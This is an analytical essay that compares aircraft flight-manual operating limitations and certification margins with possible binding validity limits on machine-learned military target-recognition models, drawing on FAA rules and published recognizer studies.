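# Aircraft flight-manual limitations as a model for limits on learned targeting models

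## What a flight-manual limitation is, and what a targeting model lacks

An aircraft flight manual contains the operating limitations, procedures and performance data for a type of aircraft, in a form approved by an aviation authority. It is abbreviated AFM, for Airplane Flight Manual in American rules and Aeroplane Flight Manual in European rules. The limitations cover speed, weight, weather and the use of onboard systems, and pilots must by law stay within them.

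Armed forces and arms makers are working on recognizers, machine-learned models that label objects in sensor data as military targets or not. Like an aircraft, a recognizer works in some conditions and fails in others. Published research on recognizers reports their test scores, but these scores don't prohibit any use. Aviation has an established process for turning test results into prohibitions, and it starts well before anyone writes the flight manual.

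### Where the manual comes from

The flight manual is a product of type certification, the process by which an authority approves the design of a new aircraft. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer applies, agrees with the FAA on which rules the design has to meet, and plans how to show compliance with each of them. Building and testing follow. The manufacturer has to finish its documents, including the flight manual, before the FAA issues the type certificate. Approval for mass production comes last. The FAA estimates that a new type takes five to nine years.

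The burden of proof lies with the manufacturer. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant to show that the design complies, submit the means used to show it, and certify compliance in a statement. The FAA then makes its own finding and may run any flight or ground test it needs. European practice is similar. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists analysis, simulation, ground tests such as bird strikes, and flight tests as ways of showing compliance.

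Under 14 CFR 21.41, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Type certificate*, an airplane's type certificate includes its operating limitations as well as its design. The limitations are therefore conditions of the FAA's approval, which covers the airplane only when it is flown within them.

### The parts of the manual

The FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012) is an advisory circular, which gives manufacturers guidance but does not have the force of regulation. It recommends that a manual begin with introductory pages containing the approving official's signature and a log of revisions, followed by the limitations, operating procedures, performance data and loading instructions, in that order.

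The limitations section includes maximum weights and speeds, the minimum crew, the kinds of operation the airplane may undertake (at night, in icing, far from an airport), and restrictions on equipment such as the autopilot. A typical entry requires the crew to keep engine ice protection on whenever icing conditions exist or seem likely. The section also has to define icing conditions, which in flight mean an air temperature of 10 °C or below with visible moisture in any form. A pilot can check both the temperature and the moisture from the cockpit.

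Performance data show how much runway the airplane needs, or how well it climbs, at a given weight, altitude, temperature and wind. Most of this is information, but some of it is also binding. Maximum takeoff weight can vary with runway length and temperature, and a manufacturer may put that variation in a performance chart and make the chart a limitation by referring to it in the limitations section.

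Manuals can also contain material that the FAA has not approved. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* (2014), manufacturers must keep the approved parts separate and clearly distinct from the rest. Each approved page bears the words "FAA Approved" and a date or revision number. Unapproved material can include landing distances on slush or snow, which are useful to a pilot but are labeled as guidance and placed in another section. In an undated draft that would replace the 2012 circular, also titled *Airplane Flight Manual*, the FAA notes that some applicants disliked the phrase "not FAA approved" because it might look bad next to older manuals that left such pages blank. The agency was willing to consider other wording but would not accept blank pages, because the cover sheet could lead a reader to think they were approved.

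### What makes a limitation binding

The FAA says a limitation "establishes the approved bounds of operation of the airplane or its systems", and EASA's *CS 25.1581 General* uses almost the same words. Both agencies want limitations written in mandatory language. The FAA draft goes further and recommends words like "must" and "prohibited", which the other sections of the manual should then avoid. It also advises that a limitation should require somebody to act, and that manufacturers should not use limitations to describe an aircraft's shortcomings. By that standard, "Use beyond 2 km is prohibited" would qualify as a limitation, but "accuracy declines at long range" would not.

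A flight-manual limitation gets its legal force from a separate operating rule, 14 CFR 91.9, which appears in the eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*. No person may operate a civil aircraft without complying with the operating limitations in its approved flight manual, markings and placards. The rule contains no speeds or weights but refers to the manual, so a number from one manufacturer's flight tests becomes a legal duty for everyone who flies the type, with penalties for breach. A current approved manual must also be available in the aircraft. For certain operations, a companion rule, 14 CFR 91.505, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Familiarity with Operating Limitations and Emergency Equipment*, requires the pilot in command to become familiar with the manual before the flight.

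Rule 91.9 contains one very narrow exception. A helicopter pilot using a heliport built over water may pass momentarily through a prohibited combination of height and speed if the takeoff or landing requires it, the water allows a safe ditching, and the helicopter has adequate flotation gear for one. The rule covers only civil aircraft, so a military authority would have to issue any equivalent for military aircraft and recognizers.

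The manual also contains FAA-approved procedures, which are step-by-step methods for normal flight, malfunctions and emergencies. The 2012 FAA circular recommends opening that section with a notice that the procedures are guidance and that an operator may develop equivalent ones under the applicable operating rules. An airline can therefore write its own checklist for an engine fire, but it must keep to the manual's maximum speed. This division makes sense because there may be several sound ways to handle an engine fire, whereas no one has shown that flying above the maximum speed is safe.

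### How a recognizer learns, and its two errors

Engineers build a recognizer from images in which people have marked each vehicle with a box and a name. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in the images and produces its own boxes and names, each with a confidence score. A training algorithm measures the gap between the network's output and the human markings, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes rules for recognizing vehicles by their turrets or tracks. The engineers then run the finished network on images they held back from training and count its mistakes.

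Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it has a target. The munition carries an infrared camera and a model that recognizes armored vehicles. Its engineers trained the model on footage of farmland in summer and autumn, by day and night, at distances of 0.5 to 2.0 km. An operator sees each label the model assigns on a screen and decides whether to attack.

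The invented recognizer can make two kinds of error that matter. It can label a civilian or protected object as a military target (a false target), or it can leave a real armored vehicle unlabeled (a missed target). The recognizer issues a label only when its confidence score passes a threshold, so raising the threshold removes some false targets but causes more missed ones.

Researchers usually report two other quantities, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and the rest are missed targets. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and it depends on how many civilian vehicles are present. Say the invented recognizer finds 95% of armored vehicles and wrongly labels 1% of civilian ones as armored. In a test with 1,000 of each, it produces 950 correct labels and 10 false targets, a precision of 99%. On a road with 20 armored vehicles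 and 2,000 civilian ones, the same error rates give 19 correct labels and 20 false targets, a precision of 49%.

### Why a test score does not travel

The error rates in that example were fixed, but in practice they change, sometimes by a lot. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) built a real detector fairly similar to the invented one. They trained it on four vehicles (a T-72 tank, a wheeled armored vehicle, a pickup and an SUV), using infrared footage that the US Army had recorded in a desert. Each vehicle drove in a 100-meter circle so that the camera saw it from every side, at distances from 1 to 5 km.

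Their main measure was mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds and averages the result over the vehicle types. At the distances in the training set, 1.0 to 2.5 km, the detector scored 99.6%. At 3.0 km it scored 37.7%. Recall for the tank fell from 99.5% to 61.8%, and only 28% of its "pickup" labels were right. It is impossible to tell from these figures how many of its errors were false targets in the military sense, since a wrong "tank" label could have been given to an SUV, the other armored vehicle or a patch of hot ground. Safdar and colleagues list the missing analysis of false alarm rates as a limitation.

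Infrared recognition seems to be possible at 3 km. Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao (2023), in *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a classifier of ten vehicle types on the same Army footage, with every distance in the training set. It was 99.45% accurate at 3 km, stayed above 99% out to 4 km and was still 93.55% accurate at 5 km. The comparison is rough because their classifier had the easier job of naming vehicles in cropped images, and because they divided the images at random, so many test frames probably had near-duplicates in the training set. Still, the sharp drop in performance just past 2.5 km in the first study looks like a result of the model's training data, which retraining would move, whereas an airliner's maximum speed can't be changed by training.

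Flying closer is not always safer, either. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained infrared vehicle detectors on three sets of drone footage and tested them on two others. The score was 50.8 on footage with a viewpoint like that of the training data, but 25.6 on footage from drones flying much lower, where the vehicles looked bigger. The cameras also differed, so height may not fully explain the drop, but an operator who flew lower for a better look could easily have made detection worse. A vehicle's appearance in infrared also depends on whether its engine has been running and on earlier weather. Unlike the pilot's icing conditions, these are hard to check from a distance.

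Tests on military imagery gave similar results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway, which could not have been in any public model's training data. The best model reached an average precision of nearly 30%. Extra training on civilian drone pictures raised scores on aerial views but lowered them on ground views. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on data from the intended setting is still crucial. Their study and that of Eker and colleagues show little about false targets, because both merged all vehicles into one class, so a family car labelled "vehicle" counts as a correct detection.

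### From a score to a limit

A validity limit is a stated bound on the operating conditions under which a recognizer's tested error rates are claimed to hold. An accurate limit for Safdar and colleagues' detector might be desert terrain, the four vehicles and type of camera in their paper, and distances of 1.0 to 2.5 km. The paper already contains most of the information needed to write this limit.

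Such a sentence is still far from an operating limitation. In flight-manual terms, the research literature on recognizers provides patchy performance data and no limitations section. A validity limit marks where the evidence ends but does not require a soldier to stop there. Could validity limits bind soldiers as flight-manual limits bind pilots, and what would that take? Proposals to borrow from airworthiness for military AI already exist, and doing so can seem to require only writing the rules.

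The invented recognizer suggests that a targeting model lacks more than mandatory wording. Its makers could write "the operator must not attack on the recognizer's label beyond 2.0 km." But 2.0 km is only where their training footage stopped, and no test has established the error rates on either side of it. No authority has approved the limit, and no equivalent of 91.9 makes it binding. It also omits the season, which may matter more than the distance if the first unit to receive the munition deploys in January.

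## Choosing which conditions to limit

The makers of the hypothetical recognizer drafted a limit on distance because they had a figure for it. Aircraft manufacturers instead start from a list of quantities to limit, most of which regulations specify in advance. The FAA's 2012 circular on flight manuals lists the main ones. The last two columns of the table below add how a crew learns each value and what the crew can do about it.

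| Quantity | Typical limitation | How the crew knows the value | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Maximum for taxi, takeoff and landing | Adds up airplane, fuel, passengers and cargo | Leave cargo or fuel behind |
| Center of gravity | Forward and rear bounds | Works it out from the loading plan | Move the load |
| Altitude | Minimum and maximum for each phase of flight | Altimeter, airport elevation | Fly lower, use another airport |
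| Air temperature | Minimum and maximum | Thermometer | Wait |
| Tailwind | Normally 10 knots for takeoff and landing | Report from the control tower | Use the runway in the other direction |
| Runway slope | Normally 2% up or down | Airport chart | Use another runway |
| Kinds of operation | Night, icing, long flights over water | Flight plan, forecast | Change the route or stay on the ground |
| Systems | Restrictions on equipment such as the autopilot | Switches and displays | Turn the system off |

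The FAA has no general test for what can be a limit, but the quantity in every row of the table meets three criteria: it affects safety, the crew can find out its value, and the crew can do something about it.

The official texts support each of these. The circular describes the manual as a source of information needed to operate the airplane safely, and it calls for speed limits in the units shown on the cockpit instruments. For helicopters, the eCFR's *§ 29.1583 Operating limitations* requires loading instructions that "allow ready observance of the limitations" when many loadings are possible. The regulations also exclude procedures that the crew can't control from the manual. That rule doesn't cover limitations, but a limit on something the crew couldn't influence or avoid would be equally pointless.

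A crew can calculate a value that no gauge shows, as they do for the center of gravity in most airplanes. Some of the numbers are defaults that a manufacturer can change by providing evidence. For example, the FAA may approve runway slopes steeper than 2% if the manufacturer validates their effects. A crosswind in which test pilots have landed can be left out of the limitations section if it did not prove limiting.

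### Icing, a hazard the crew cannot measure

Ice on the wings or in the engines affects safety, but it is hard to measure. How fast it builds up depends on how much liquid water a cloud holds and on the size of the droplets, and few cockpits have an instrument for either. The FAA therefore defines icing conditions by temperature and visible moisture. Fog counts as visible moisture when visibility is a mile or less. Snow, slush or standing water on the ground also counts if the engines might suck it in.

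The threshold is 10 °C, although water freezes at 0 °C, partly because air cools as it speeds up over a wing. According to an older FAA circular, the wing can therefore reach freezing point when the surrounding air is a few degrees warmer. In flight, the crew also reads total air temperature, which is higher than the temperature of the undisturbed air because air warms as it is compressed against the probe. The rest is margin, which manufacturers set differently. *Aircraft and In Flight Icing Risks*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, gives thresholds between 3 °C and 10 °C depending on the type of aircraft.

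The definition of icing conditions is too broad. It includes visible moisture below freezing, but the magazine FLYING points out that clouds made entirely of ice crystals do not stick to an airframe. A crew that follows the definition will sometimes run the ice protection when it isn't needed, which uses some engine air or electrical power but doesn't interrupt the flight.

After an ATR 72 airliner crashed in icing conditions in October 1994, the FAA rejected the option of having pilots judge ice on the airframe by eye, in *Activation of Ice Protection* (2009). Ice is hard to see at night, when the crew is busy, or when the ice is clear. In some accidents and incidents the crew had not noticed the ice, and in others they had seen it and judged it too slight to matter. New designs must therefore have an automatic ice detector, defined visual cues backed by a detector, or a definition of icing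 conditions based on temperature and visible moisture. *Activation of Ice Protection* (2011) carried the same options into an operating rule, with the aim of "relieving the flightcrew of the need for judging when to activate" the system.

One operator, Ameriflight, objected that acting early could do harm. It argued that the rubber boots that inflate to crack ice off some wings work better if the ice first grows thick. The FAA answered with wind tunnel tests. At 108 knots and −10 °C, boots that inflated every minute from the first sign of ice took 15 minutes to shed it effectively. When the testers waited for a quarter of an inch to form, the boots took 20 minutes.

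The icing definition is crude, but its errors have minor consequences, and the FAA tested the claim that they were serious. A recognizer has no equivalent of ice protection to switch on. If the conditions are doubtful, the operator's main remedy is not to use its labels, so errors from a crude definition could have much more serious consequences. Letting the operator decide instead whether the picture looks clear enough has the same weakness as letting pilots judge the ice.

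### Target, sensor and environment

Target recognition researchers have also compiled a list of conditions, though for designing tests. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a 2004 US Air Force Research Laboratory paper by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, sorts operating conditions into three groups. Target conditions include the type of vehicle, its version, the equipment bolted to it and the position of its turret and hatches. Sensing conditions include noise and the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the sensor looks. Environmental conditions include the location and whatever surrounds the vehicle.

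System health is another useful group of conditions to limit. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) lists it alongside environmental and operational parameters. The group would include faults such as a dirty lens or a failing detector, some of which a munition could check for before launch.

Wise and colleagues applied their scheme to MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military program that recorded radar images of vehicles in Alabama in 1995 and Florida in 1996. The sensor was a synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) described the harder cases the program meant to cover: changed viewing angles, moved turrets, added equipment, partial concealment and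 differences between vehicles of the same type.

Their paper favored recognition systems that predict how a vehicle would look under new conditions. It described systems that match against recorded examples as "constrained to those scenarios represented in the reference data base". Today's learned recognizers are closer to these matching systems.

In the standard test, researchers train models on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types at a depression angle of 17° and test them on 3,203 images at 15°. In each extended test, they change one condition by raising the angle to 30° or 45°, substituting other versions of a vehicle, adding noise, lowering the resolution or blanking out 10% to 50% of the target. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) surveys the results. Average accuracy was 99.1% in one common version of the standard test,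 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°, where the best method reached 91.72%.

It would have been a mistake in 2020 to base a manual's limit of a little above 30° on these figures, partly because the angle tests used only three vehicles (a howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun), which look quite different from one another. The tests also did little to measure how models handle false targets. Wise and colleagues had set aside a bulldozer, a truck and 1,160 target-like patches of empty landscape as things to reject, but in most later studies every picture showed one of the known vehicles, so "none of them" was never the right answer. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones, so a limit that used the term "extended conditions" would be imprecise.

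The survey noted a worse flaw, that a method could score well with the target absent. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured this by training and testing a modern network on images with the vehicle and everything near it blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% by chance. Each vehicle's images evidently shared something in the surrounding ground, and the network had learned it.

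### Which conditions matter most

A newer dataset allows a comparison between conditions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, flew radars on drones over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. They trained ten networks and changed one condition between training and testing. The best network in each test scored as follows:

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
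|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30–60° | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction the vehicle faces, from one 60° sector to the rest | 29.0% |

These results give a rough order of priority for limits. The direction the vehicle faces mattered most, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is easy to misjudge. Band and polarization, which the operator knows exactly because they are radar settings, mattered least.

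Shaya used the same dataset to study why a network fails in new scenes. The network scored 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. When Shaya removed the background and retrained the network, its score in new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors there. Most of the drop remained, and Shaya's experiment does not explain it.

The useful measure for depression angle was the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The older tests found 98% at a gap of 13°, but they used three vehicles instead of 40. A limit on angle therefore depends on what the recognizer has to tell apart, and a limit set for one group of vehicles can't be applied to another.

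Shaya also tried an incomplete library, in which 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. At a gap of 45°, the network correctly identified only 9.0% of images of those ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, although the published results do not include confidence scores. The network also had no way to answer "unknown". Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst whenever the angle gap for a candidate vehicle is large. This comes close to an operating limitation, because the radar's operators always know the viewing angle and the rule specifies an action, but it does not define how large the gap must be.

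### Five conditions for the invented recognizer

Before launch, the operator of the invented munition knows the date, the hour, the map and the planned flying height, but very little about the vehicle. The five conditions that seem most likely to need limits are range, background, thermal contrast, obscuration and target variant, and they differ in how much the operator can know about them before launch. All the figures for lost use below are also invented.

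Range is the easiest. The munition has an altimeter and a camera that tilts by a measured angle, so over flat ground its distance from an object is

range = height ÷ sin(depression angle).

At a height of 600 m, a camera angle of 30° below the horizontal gives a range of 1,200 m, and an angle of 17.5° gives a range of 2.0 km. The operator can't know before launch where a vehicle will be, but can read the range in flight and fly closer, which takes a minute or two. Flying closer at a constant height steepens the view, to 37° at 1.0 km. Shaya's results come from radar and may not carry over to infrared, but they suggest that the angle could need its own limit.

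The operator can read the background from a map and the season from a calendar. A limit of "Farmland, June to November" would match the training footage, but it would rule out every town and forest, and half the year. These words also may not describe what the network responds to. The MSTAR vehicles stood on similar open grass, and no map would have distinguished the patches of ground that made them identifiable. A limit on background can therefore appear to meet all three criteria and still restrict the wrong thing.

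Thermal contrast, the difference in apparent temperature between a vehicle and its surroundings, is harder. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026), a study of cameras that record many wavelengths, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the gap between target and average background by how much the background itself varies. For a single temperature reading it reduces to

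contrast = |target − background average| ÷ background standard deviation.

A vehicle 6 °C warmer than a field that varies by 2 °C has a contrast of 3. On stony ground that varies by 6 °C, the same temperature difference gives a contrast of 1. Calculating contrast requires the vehicle's temperature, which the operator doesn't have before launch. In flight, the munition could calculate contrast for objects it has already labeled, but not for vehicles it has missed.

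The limit could use time of day as a proxy for thermal contrast. Parked vehicles and the ground are often at similar temperatures around sunrise and sunset, so the limit might prohibit use for an hour before and after each. That would remove four hours a day, or 17%. But clouds and rain shift the times when contrast is low, and a vehicle with a warm engine may stand out throughout. It's also unclear whether low contrast belongs among the safety limits. Safdar and colleagues note that weather and time of day weaken a vehicle's heat signature, but this might cause mostly missed targets and few false ones. The makers would have to test which errors it causes before giving up four hours a day.

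A limit such as "no more than 30% obscured" would be unusable, because the operator would need to know the outline of the hidden part. It is also difficult to test, because researchers usually imitate obscuration by blanking out pixels, and Liu and colleagues found that real obscuration looks different. A minimum distance from trees could be used instead. If the farmland consists of square fields 400 m across with trees on every side, and the limit prohibits attacks within 50 m of the trees, a square of 300 m by 300 m remains in each field, or 56% of the area.

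Together, the limits on season, hour and trees would leave the munition usable for about 23% of the year's combined hours and farmland (0.5 × 0.83 × 0.56). By contrast, the icing definition barely restricts an airliner's use. An army that had paid for the munition would press for looser limits, or for more training data and tests to justify them.

No stand-in works well for the target variant. Vehicles of one type differ in their side skirts, fuel barrels and added armor, and research datasets include few of these variants. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that MSTAR has three variants for only two of its ten vehicle types. An intelligence report might list the armored vehicles in an area, but false targets depend on the civilian vehicles, and no report will list every tractor and improvised truck. If Shaya's finding holds for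 infrared, the recognizer would tend to label an unfamiliar vehicle as a type it was trained on. The army could require the operator to identify each vehicle by other means before attacking. That would be safer, but the recognizer would then only find vehicles for the operator to identify.

### Conditions that an adversary can change

Unlike the weather an aircraft flies in, an adversary who learns a recognizer's limits can react to them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists deliberate interference, such as jamming and image changes designed to cause errors, alongside ordinary variation in targets and surroundings. Safdar and colleagues note that military forces try to hide their vehicles.

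The 23% figure in the estimate of lost use counts hours and land, so it would hold for targets only if vehicles were spread evenly over both. Crews that expect an attack will favor the trees, so the munition might be able to lawfully attack far fewer than 23% of vehicles. A ban on use in towns could also encourage an adversary to move vehicles among civilians, but dropping the ban would expose those civilians to a recognizer that nobody had tested in towns.

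An airliner's limits can be public because nobody gains by pushing the aircraft outside them. An army could classify a recognizer's limits, but that would help only partly, because every operator has to know them and an adversary could infer some of them by observing when the munitions stop arriving.

An enemy crew can also alter a vehicle's heat, cover and outline, the three conditions that the operator can't read before launch, though it can't change the season or the munition's height. The makers could test against known kinds of concealment and decoy and state the error rates, but an error rate measured against one kind of concealment would be weak evidence about another.

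## Setting a limit by flight test: speed, load and crosswind

Once a manufacturer has chosen a quantity to limit, it must set a value. For an airliner's maximum speed, engineers pick a cruise speed, work out how far a crew could accidentally exceed it, and design the airplane to survive that. Test pilots then fly toward the edge of that range to check that the engineers were right.

### From cruise speed to operating limit

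The manufacturer chooses the design cruise speed within bounds. Under 14 CFR 25.335, in the eCFR's *Design airspeeds*, it must exceed the design speed for the strongest gusts by at least 1.32 times a reference gust velocity, because turbulence can push an airplane's speed up. It need not exceed the fastest speed the airplane can hold in level flight at maximum continuous power. Take an invented airliner with a gust speed of 280 knots and a reference gust of 33 knots. Its design cruise speed must be at least 324 knots, and its makers choose 350. (These are equivalent airspeeds, which correct for air density so that a given figure always means the same air pressure on the structure.)

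Next comes the design dive speed, and the rule offers two ways to set it. The simple way is to keep the cruise speed at or below 80% of the dive speed, which would put the dive speed at about 438 knots. The other way is to calculate the gap from an imagined upset. The airplane is flying steadily at 350 knots when something disturbs it. It flies for 20 seconds along a path 7.5° below its original one, and then the crew pulls up at 1.5 g, so that the wings carry one and a half times the airplane's weight. If thrust and drag stay in balance during the descent, gravity alone adds speed:

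speed gain = 9.81 m/s² × sin 7.5° × 20 s = 25.6 m/s, or about 50 knots.

A full calculation would include the extra drag at higher speed, which lowers the figure, and the denser air lower down, which raises it. The gap must also be wide enough for gusts, jet streams, instrument errors and differences between individual airplanes, and the manufacturer has to use the larger of the two figures. If those factors need 30 knots, the upset gives the larger gap and the design dive speed is 400 knots. This method takes more analysis than the 80% rule, but a structure built for 400 knots can be lighter than one built for 438.

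The airplane must also be free of flutter, a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into the bending and twisting of a wing or tail, and which can tear an airplane apart in seconds. Under 14 CFR 25.629, in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, the flutter-free range has to extend 15% past the design dive speed, to 460 knots in this case. Test crews don't fly that fast, and manufacturers normally cover this region by analysis. Some of the required combinations of airspeed and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) correspond to altitudes below sea level, according to the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024).

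The demonstrated dive speed is the fastest speed that crews reach in flight tests, and it may be lower than the design dive speed. Suppose they stop at 390 knots, 10 knots below the design figure. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) explains that the operating limit must then also drop by 10 knots, because the 50-knot gap has to fit below a speed that somebody has flown. The operating limit is therefore 340 knots.

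Crews also upset the real airplane on purpose. They push the nose down for five seconds until the wings carry only half the airplane's weight. They roll to between 45° and 60° and let go of the controls, and they imitate passengers and serving carts moving forward. In several of these tests the crew waits until three seconds after the airplane has passed the operating limit before starting to recover. Recovery must not require exceptional strength or skill. The guide turns the largest overshoot into a second ceiling:

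operating limit ≤ demonstrated dive speed − overshoot − 3 knots − 6 knots.

The 3 knots allow for differences between airspeed systems as built, and the 6 knots for errors in the overspeed warning. With a worst overshoot of 38 knots, this ceiling is 343 knots. The design cruise speed of 350 knots is a third ceiling, and the lowest of the three becomes the limit. The invented airliner ends up with these speeds:

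| Speed | Knots | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum operating speed | 340 | The lowest of the three ceilings |
| Overspeed warning | 346 | Operating limit plus 6 knots |
| Design cruise speed | 350 | The manufacturer's choice |
| Demonstrated dive speed | 390 | The fastest speed flown in tests |
| Design dive speed | 400 | The 20-second upset |
| End of the flutter-free range | 460 | Design dive speed plus 15% |

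Nothing happens to the airplane at 341 knots, because the operating limit is set below the dive speed. Under 14 CFR 25.1505, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, the limit must be low enough to make it "highly improbable" that a crew will exceed the dive speed by accident, and EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* (2003) has the same wording. The size of the margin therefore depends mostly on how crews, gusts and instruments behave. The 2.0 km limit that the makers of the invented recognizer drafted has no margin for an error in the range reading or for a vehicle that drives away during the attack.

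At high altitude the manufacturer sets the limit as a Mach number. It must be at least 0.07 below the design dive Mach number, or at least 0.05 below if an analysis that includes the airplane's automatic systems justifies it. A design dive Mach number of 0.89 would allow a limit of 0.82, or 0.84 with the smaller margin. The Code of Federal Regulations has a cruder rule for small helicopters, which caps their never-exceed speed at 0.9 times speeds the manufacturer has established and requires no upset calculation.

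The 7.5° upset is a convention and may change. A working group advising the FAA reviewed incidents in which airliners greatly exceeded their speed limits, and proposed adding a 15° upset for airplanes whose flight computers protect against overspeed.

### Load: what the factor of 1.5 is for

The margin for structural strength is mostly a single fixed number. The eCFR defines limit load as the greatest load expected in service and ultimate load as limit load times a factor of safety, normally 1.5. The structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, though it may deform permanently under ultimate load.

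If the invented airliner weighs 70 tonnes and its makers design it for maneuvers of 2.5 g, its wings must produce 175 tonnes of lift at limit load and 263 tonnes at ultimate load, or 3.75 g. An airplane that meets the limit-load requirement can go through the worst expected maneuver and fly again. The ultimate-load requirement protects the people on board against what the engineers did not expect, such as a stronger gust or a weaker part. The flight manual gives the crew only the 2.5 g limit, so pilots are never allowed to use the factor of safety.

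Some parts need a safety factor above 1.5 because engineers know less about them. For a non-critical casting that inspectors have only examined by eye, the manufacturer must multiply the factor by another 2.0, for a total of 3.0. The extra factor can fall to 1.0 if the manufacturer tests pieces cut from sample castings, inspects every casting inside and out, and loads three of them to prove their strength. The manufacturer can thus choose between a large margin and more evidence. Material strengths also have a statistical basis, and where a single part carries the whole load, the material must have a 99% probability of meeting the design value, at 95% confidence.

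Metal fatigue has a limit that resembles a recognizer's validity limit. This "limit of validity" is the number of flights or flight hours for which tests on a full-scale structure have shown that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. The FAA may certify a type before those tests finish, but until they do, no airplane may exceed half the number of cycles that the test structure has completed. If the structure has completed 40,000 simulated flights, no airplane in service may fly more than 20,000. The limit is binding even though it marks the extent of the test evidence rather than a known point of failure. It appears in the maintenance instructions because a pilot could do little about it in flight.

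### Crosswind and tailwind: what testers showed, and what crews may do

Crosswind works differently, because test crews can't choose the wind. Under 14 CFR 25.237, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Wind velocities*, the manufacturer must establish a crosswind in which takeoff and landing on a dry runway are safe. It must be at least 20 knots or 20% of the airplane's stalling speed in landing configuration, whichever is greater, but need not exceed 25 knots. An airliner that stalls at 110 knots would need at least 22 knots. A related rule, in the eCFR's *Directional stability and control*, requires that the airplane not swerve uncontrollably on the ground in crosswinds up to the same minimum. The manufacturer can show compliance with both rules in one series of tests.

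Even measuring the wind takes some care. The FAA guide calls for a continuous recording from the start of the takeoff roll to a height of 50 feet, and from 50 feet to the end of the landing. Engineers average the crosswind over that time and convert it to a standard height of 10 meters, because wind is slower near the ground. The guide gives a formula for the change with height:

wind at height 2 = wind at height 1 × (height 2 ÷ height 1)^(1/7).

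A wind reading of 20 knots at 2 meters becomes 25 knots when corrected to 10 meters, so an uncorrected reading could be wrong by 5 knots, the difference between the rule's two figures.

Suppose test crews land in a 27-knot crosswind with control to spare. They have shown that 27 knots is safe but have learned little about 35. The rule never requires a demonstration above 25 knots, so the manufacturer has no strong reason to test in stronger wind. Calling 27 knots a limit would suggest that something goes wrong above it, which nobody has observed. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers publish such a figure outside the limitations section, as a demonstrated value. If the test pilots run short of control, the figure becomes a limitation. It can also be limiting for one kind of operation, such as automatic landing, and not for another.

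Because 27 knots is a demonstrated value, the manual does not prohibit landing in a stronger crosswind, but it gives no evidence that such a landing is safe. The pilot decides, unless the airline has set a lower limit. A reader can easily mistake the figure for a prohibition, or for an assurance that the aircraft can handle more.

A manufacturer that has shown safe takeoffs and landings in tailwinds above the usual 10 knots can put the higher figure in the limitations section, but the FAA suggests adding that the finding "does not constitute operational approval" to use tailwinds above 10 knots. Whether a particular airline, with its own runways and crews, may operate in those stronger tailwinds is a separate decision.

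Test results also depend on how the test pilots flew. Some manufacturers had written procedures for engine failure on takeoff as if they were mandatory. The FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual Procedures Associated with Performance Limitations* (1963) explained that these procedures describe how the test crews obtained the published performance, and that a pilot would have to follow them to reproduce it. Only the resulting maximum weight is the limitation.

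### Approaching an edge in small steps

Before test crews approach the dive speed, they need good reason to think the airplane will survive. The FAA guide advises against flying beyond the conditions for which structural tests and calculations are complete. For flutter, engineers first build a mathematical model of the airplane's stiffness, mass and aerodynamic forces. They then check the model by shaking the airplane on the ground and sometimes by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel.

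Engineers look at damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away. In one common method that the FAA describes, they assume that friction within the structure supplies damping of 0.03. Up to the design dive speed, the air must not feed energy into any important vibration. Between that speed and 15% above it, the air may feed in energy, but no more than the structure's own damping can absorb.

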